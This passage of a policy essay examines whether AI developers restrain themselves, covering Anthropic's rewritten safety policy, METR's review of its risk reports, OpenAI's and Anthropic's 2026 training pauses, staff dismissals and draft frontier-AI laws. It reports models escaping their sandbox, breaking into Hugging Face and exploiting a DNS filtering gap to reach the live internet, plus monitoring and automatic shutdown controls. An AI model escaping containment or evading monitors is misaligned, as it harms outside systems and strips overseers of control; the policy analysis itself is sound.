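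But the old policy also had a higher threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met a revised version of this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Because Anthropic had changed the definition, most recently in July, we can't be sure that the old policy would have forced it to stop. The July change made the threshold harder to meet by excluding steady progress, even if that progress would have been far slower without AI.

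Anthropic still recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone, so it evidently didn't conclude that those safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic says it restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels" because some of the requirements might be impossible to meet without help from others. Since 2023, it had learned that governments and competitors would not necessarily follow its example. That told it mostly what it would lose by keeping its promise, and much less about whether the safeguards were needed. The rewrite therefore fits the second reading better, even if Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

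### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

The 2026 policy relies much more on publication. Anthropic sets public goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It published its second report on time, in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was also almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters.

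The August report also disclosed that a gap in the filters related to chemical and biological weapons had lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but during those months, outsiders who read its policy would have thought its protections were more complete than they were.

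The report's most disputed claim was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This mattered because the policy requires Anthropic to have an outside expert review the full report if a model doubles the pace of progress and the public version omits important information. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

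METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version of the report. It calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public report's "less than two", in effect judging that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold.

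METR also made an estimate for October, using internal data and interviews with staff. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase and other causes, such as hiring, for the rest. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic could honestly have believed in August that it was below the threshold, but the public report would have given readers little idea of how close to the threshold it was.

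Anthropic gave METR this access before declaring that it had met the threshold, and METR's findings were awkward for the company. This is evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept real scrutiny. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The redactions may well have kept other companies from speeding up, but they also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence they needed to see.

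## Pauses and withheld models at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, which left it free to keep training through a close race. In November it still delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had already halted some of its training twice, in August and September. Both companies gave up mostly time, and how much a delay hurts a company can vary widely.

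### Postponed sales and lost sales

Suppose that a new model would bring in $1 billion a month in extra profit for six months, until its successor replaces it, and the company delays it by a month and a half. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the company loses $1.5 billion for good. If the delay pushes back the successor too, the company still gets its six months of extra profit, but later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it then loses only

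$6 billion × (1 − 1.10^(−0.125)) ≈ $71 million

which is about a twentieth as much. The smaller figure assumes that no customers switch to a competitor while they wait. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what its delays cost, so outsiders can only judge which of these two cases each delay resembles.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026 OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). That month the company also disclosed a more serious problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, during testing, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

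According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company next stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. On August 7 it decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, software rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

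OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and customer products continued. OpenAI could also use some of the idle computers for other work. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said Astra needed stronger safeguards. It has since released the model, so its income from Astra was delayed rather than lost.

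Monitoring causes a more lasting loss. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, the company therefore gets about 17% less work from those it uses for monitored tasks (100 units of work for every 120 units of computing), and it can't recover that work by releasing a model later. Monitoring is also limited because, as Fortune points out, the written reasoning that the investigators read does not always reflect the model's actual goals.

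The August pause is easy to explain without assuming that OpenAI's leaders valued safety highly for its own sake. The company's models had broken into another company's systems, which could lead to lawsuits. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort, and linked the pause to how its researchers would have reacted without one.

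### The September halt and the rules that followed

On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network controls, another model got around them. The model was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days.

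This is better evidence of restraint than the August pause. The agent did little apparent harm, and outsiders might never have heard about it if OpenAI had said nothing. The company also halted much more than the single run that had gone wrong. But OpenAI now knew that its controls had a gap, and a second attack on an outside company within a few months would have strengthened the case for strict laws. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore also have stopped until it understood the problem.

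The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. The delay to OpenAI's research could have been shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because many jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI has since said that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

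During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, an "aspirational north star". On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for the stages of research, use by staff, and release to customers.

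OpenAI's new rules for research are stricter than its August rules. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so a model could continue for an hour. OpenAI now trains its models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends its output within 35 seconds.

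### Anthropic's three steps in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. On November 30 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed new laws and described what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*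 (Lotz, 2026).

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects, and kept selling its existing models. If replacing each of these employees would cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, Anthropic gave up at least $100 million a year of work on more capable models. It gets safety work in return, some of which will also improve its products.

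The second step was to stop releasing new frontier models to the general public until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. This could become the most expensive of the three steps, because it has no end date and competitors can keep launching products. It also lowers the cost of the training delay, because starting to train the next model six weeks later may not delay its sale at all if Anthropic would have had to wait for the filters anyway.

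Third, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Step | What the company postponed | What it may have lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest run | Up to two weeks of its lead, or more for the largest run |
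| OpenAI's September halt | Training and testing of its most capable models | Up to 11 days of its lead |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Nothing | About 17% of the work its monitored computers could do |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its next model | Up to six weeks of its lead |
| Anthropic's release halt | Sales of new frontier models | Customers who switch to competitors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of each new model in research | A little research progress with every model |

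### How much the delays slow AI progress

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to matter much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

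The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

Both descriptions could be right, because a customer may have to wait almost six weeks longer for the next Claude model even if Anthropic reaches some later, more dangerous level of capability only two to three days behind schedule. The six-week delay matters more for Anthropic's revenue, but the shorter one probably matters more for public safety.

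The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. They would lose 2.8 days of work by using the old one for 14 days, and 28 days of work over ten such models.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
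| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| Limiting research on more capable models to 15% of computing power | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". Anthropic's own wait would provide at most about a tenth of that, and only if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

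All of these figures are uncertain, and they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the same model as Lifland. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to emphasize how little Anthropic's steps achieve. But Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and supported several of Amodei's proposals, which makes the low estimate for the training delay more credible.

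### Could self-interest explain Anthropic's steps?

Anthropic would benefit directly from better security. Someone who stole its weights could run the model without paying to develop it, and Anthropic would lose much of its lead. Even a company that cared only about profit might wait six weeks to prevent that.

Self-interest could also explain the release halt. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as supporting continued liability for companies that cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. If Anthropic released a powerful model behind filters it considered inadequate, and someone used the model to cause a disaster, the company would have a weak defense in court. The expected penalty could easily exceed a few months of sales.

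Anthropic may also expect new laws. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. But Amodei is asking for a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted, so he doesn't seem to be trying to prevent a law. A law would also make Anthropic's competitors wait.

Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. In the rule for adopting safety measures, this hiring benefit belongs under R, along with business from customers who prefer a careful supplier.

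Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that its shares dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay, then rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The shares must therefore have already gained at least 10% in the days before the essay, so an 8% rise was not unusual for them. Still, if shareholders had expected the steps to cost Anthropic much of its future profit, the price would probably have fallen.

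Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a set of pretraining runs and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another replied that faking a delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount, which would mean Anthropic lost little ground to its main competitor.

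The training delay is probably Anthropic's best candidate for costly self-regulation. No law required it, Anthropic reports no incident that prompted it, and customers were unlikely to complain about a model that didn't exist yet. But the benefits to security and hiring may have covered its cost. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, thinks it sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

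### Resignations and dismissals

Both companies were also under pressure from their own employees. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

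People who resign give up pay and influence, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Resigning doesn't show that they are right about the risk, and colleagues who stayed had access to much of the same information. Even so, skilled researchers are hard to replace, so the threat of more departures gives a company a commercial reason to take precautions.

On October 9, eight days after the September halt ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was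 told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A company can have good reasons to control what information employees share outside it, especially when its models might help an attacker, and an employee can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. To judge whether the dismissal was fair, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. The effect on other staff doesn't depend on whether it was fair. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, OpenAI will find it harder to learn about problems early, and outsiders will hear about fewer of them.

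### Models the companies have not released

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

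If the report is accurate, the companies are giving up less by withholding these models than the models' abilities suggest. Few businesses would pay for a model that its developer can't reliably control, because it could damage their systems, as OpenAI's models damaged Hugging Face's. The companies can also use an unreleased model themselves to write code and help design its successor, which may be worth more to a frontier developer than a few months of sales.

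Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The events of July and September support this, since OpenAI's models reached outside systems during testing and training. A halt to releases protects the public from misuse by customers but does little about a model that escapes during training or speeds up development of a more dangerous one. Of Anthropic's three steps, only the 14-day wait limits how the company uses a finished model in its own research.

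## How far the platform evidence applies to AI developers, and what rules it supports

The platform cases suggest an argument about frontier developers:

1. Platforms rarely accepted a large cost for safety unless someone outside forced them to.
2. Frontier developers face commercial pressure at least as strong.
3. None of the differences between developers and platforms affects how they respond to that pressure.
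4. So developers' voluntary limits will probably fail when they become expensive.

The first premise fits the documented cases, but these over-represent refusals and mostly concern Meta. The second premise is plausible. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) points out that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next computers. Network effects gave Facebook's users a reason to stay, whereas a business can switch AI models without persuading anyone else to move.

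The third premise is the weakest, because several differences do matter. Some of them make restraint more likely and others make it less likely.

### Where AI developers differ from platforms

Meta's executives had little to fear from scam ads on Facebook, but AI developers have a personal reason for caution, because a system that escaped human control could kill them along with everyone else. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Such statements are easy to make, but the resignations and training delays of 2026 suggest that some of the fear is real.

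Competition weakens leaders' motive to prevent catastrophes that would harm them too. Suppose that four developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that stops lowers everyone's risk from about 4% to 3%, but it alone bears the losses from stopping. The motive also doesn't apply to harms that leaders don't share, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal teenager.

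Business customers also put pressure on AI developers, because a company that uses AI to write software will soon notice if the AI deletes files. But customers pay mainly for their own protection. A filter against biological weapons protects people other than the customer, and it annoys biologists when it blocks legitimate questions. Similarly, in 2017 advertisers got YouTube to keep their ads away from extremist videos, but YouTube went on recommending the videos.

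Some developers also have unusual owners or trustees. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic helps choose its directors, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. These arrangements could protect leaders who want to put safety first, but there is little evidence that they work under pressure. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Protecting leaders from shareholders also helps only if they want to put safety first. Mark Zuckerberg could have done so without fear of shareholders, because he controls a majority of Meta's votes.

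The small number of frontier developers should make it easier for them to act together, as it did for nuclear operators. Thomas expects that an industry body for AI would have perhaps a dozen members.

The possibility of sudden, irreversible harm makes voluntary limits less reliable. Facebook could measure the effect of a ranking change and reverse it within weeks, but a developer could not reverse an epidemic that its model helped someone start. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time. A developer's clean record may be equally weak evidence of safety. Smaller accidents can prompt developers to tighten their controls, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face.

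Finally, a competitor may gain when one company restrains itself, as the experiment with hidden toxic posts showed for platforms. But a platform that blocks scam ads still protects its own users, while an AI developer that pauses may achieve little if a less careful developer does the same dangerous work a month later. Anthropic gave this reason for narrowing its promise to pause, and OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules.

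So the third premise is false as stated, but a narrower conclusion still holds. Companies are most likely to keep voluntary limits that delay them only briefly or protect paying customers. Binding rules would add most when a less careful competitor is close behind and the people at risk are strangers to the company, because voluntary limits are most likely to fail then.

### The law in December 2026

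The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. AEI considers transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

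These state laws make a company's promises legally binding, as the FTC did with Facebook's privacy promises in 2012. They also give companies the same reason to promise less, so the law needs to set minimum requirements.

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. A June executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to new models for security tests. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that such reviews help the government understand a model, but that accountability also requires standards and independent evaluation. The organization runs self-regulation programs for other industries, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

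The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models, but had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

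The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office for the FRONTIER Act. For Anthropic's draft, it draws on Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a license from the Commerce Department | Register with the department but need no license |
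| Who can stop a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, subject to court review | A federal court, if the department persuades it |
| Can officials set and update standards? | Yes, for evaluators and safety frameworks | No |
| State frontier safety laws | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, and that its draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, a court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

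Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, it said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company had reason to fear arbitrary treatment, because the government had restricted exports of its latest models in June. The draft is still evidence that a company can support regulation in general while resisting the parts that would bind it most.

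### Penalties scaled to the gain

Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan because the threatened fines exceeded what it could earn by refusing. By the same logic, an AI developer that cares only about profit will break a rule if the gain exceeds the expected fine.

In the invented example from the section on the 2026 pauses, a six-week delay to a model cost the developer $71 million if the delay only postponed sales, and $1.5 billion if those sales were lost. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and a one in four chance of being fined if it skips the delay.

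| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected fine | Enough to secure the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | No |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $150 million | Only if it merely postpones sales |

Even the European maximum would therefore fail in a close race, when a delay is most likely to lose customers permanently.

The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order to stop using a model. The model in the example earns an extra $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day. If a court counted one violation a day, the developer could defy the order, pay the maximum fine and still keep about $23 million a day. The act would also make willful defiance a crime, which executives would have more reason to fear. Congress could make the fine a stronger deterrent by tying it to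 the revenue from the model concerned. It would also need to say how courts should count violations, since Meta's dispute in New Mexico is largely about how to count them.

### Duties that apply everywhere at once

When Taiwan blocked scam ads, Meta's auction placed more of them in other countries. Companies can confine some AI safeguards to one place more easily than others. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a test it runs to satisfy California also protects people in Texas. But a developer can switch filters on and off by location, as X did with some of Grok's image tools. Rules on testing and securing models are therefore more likely to protect people in other places than rules on how models are used.

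*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the federal bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But under the bill, states could no longer set their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. They could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

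An earlier version, released in June, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal research group LawAI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should pass it only if it were changed to leave more to the states and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

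The platform evidence supports a national minimum much better than a ban on stricter state laws. Taiwan demanded universal verification when most governments did not, and this showed them that Meta could comply. If a national authority had stopped Taiwan, regulators elsewhere would have had one fewer example to learn from.

### Inspections that companies cannot stage

Japanese officials judged Meta by searching its public ad library, so Meta cleaned up the results of the searches the officials were likely to run. Inspectors of AI developers would need to see more than the developers choose to show them.

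The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records "at any time". An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. These evaluators could turn to an official with the power to act, like the nuclear industry's inspectors but unlike the outside certifiers of chemical companies.

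The main weakness is that developers would choose their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Licensing reduces this danger if officials are willing to withdraw licenses. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and audit them against those outcomes. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how the government regulates it. Thomas objects that officials would have to repeat much of the private regulators' testing to check it. It would be cheaper for the agency to assign evaluators itself and pay them from a fee on developers.

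Two AI companies have already voluntarily given independent evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

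A company would find it much harder to mislead people who watch its daily work than officials who search a public database. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators depend on the company's continued consent, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Redactions can also limit what the public learns, as METR found when Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence from a public report.

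### Protection for staff who report

Outsiders would know little about Facebook's ranking tests if Frances Haugen had not copied the documents. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks. The June draft of the federal bill would also have barred companies from retaliating against them, according to TensorFeed. But the version introduced in July gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. California's protections might survive if the bill passes, because employee protection is not among the subjects it would stop states from regulating.

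OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, one of whom had been talking to METR, led to a dispute. A law could prevent some disputes of this kind by naming licensed evaluators as people to whom employees may disclose safety information. Such a law would be hard to enforce because a company can give other reasons for firing someone. Even a researcher who wins in court may struggle to find work in such a small industry.

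### Liability

AI developers may not have the protection from lawsuits that Section 230 gives platforms. Hadfield and Freedman note in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that families are already suing developers under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while several families were suing it. Such lawsuits work well for harms that are frequent and limited in size.

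They work much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $500 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than a tenth of what prevention is worth. Insurance doesn't solve the problem. Thomas writes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial aircraft.

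Some proposals would combine liability with inspection, an approach that Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, promotes. An Ohio bill would let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed organization had verified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would encourage developers to accept inspection without forcing them to. If the inspections were weak, however, the law would mainly protect careless companies from lawsuits by people they had harmed.

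### Industry bodies under state supervision

Thomas proposes an AI industry body that, unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, would have real penalties. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA can fine members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can reverse them.

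Under Thomas's plan, every large developer would have to join a single body, supervised by a new government agency. Member companies and independent directors would share its board. The body could require tests before release and suspend a model that had not undergone them. Because the rules would bind every member, no company would lose business to another member by following them, and Congress could exempt the cooperation from competition law. Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately while the agency decided whether to reverse them.

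The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, could become this body. Every major American developer except xAI belonged to it when Thomas wrote in April 2026, but it has no legal powers. Having few members makes agreement easier, but it also makes capture easier, since a dozen very powerful companies would hold seats on the board that regulates them. Thomas acknowledges this risk and recommends strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. FINRA's record is another reason for caution, since Bernie Madoff ran his fraud from within the industry it oversees.

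### Limits agreed among the companies

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree to limit how capable their models become. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in an essay eight days later. Developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

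Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. After pretraining, a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has never seen, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is. A perplexity of 2 means that it is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity)

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) on OpenAI's unpublished code. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). A ceiling based on this loss would have to be precise, because small differences in it can separate very different models.

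Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own scores but noted that companies' scores aren't comparable because each company tests on its own code. He also argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A limit on loss alone would also have failed to distinguish between two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of that difference came from training done after OpenAI measures the loss.

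An independent body could solve the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. Solving the second also requires testing the finished model, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other measures. But OpenAI has not said exactly where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check. Its essays also don't name an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators embedded in the companies.

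Without a verifier, each company would have to trust its competitors' reports about private tests, with billions of dollars at stake. Competition law may also prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The proposal is therefore most useful as a starting point for a supervised agreement.

### The case against binding rules

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards would govern AI better than government regulation because the people who write them know the technology, can revise them quickly and apply them across borders. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may ignore or capture such standards, but they think it unfair to compare real standards with an idealized regulator.

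Voluntary technical standards have worked well for the internet, but their success is weak evidence that companies would follow expensive safety standards. A company that ignores an internet standard makes a product that can't connect to everyone else's, so it has a commercial reason to follow the standard, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test saves time and may not lose anything.

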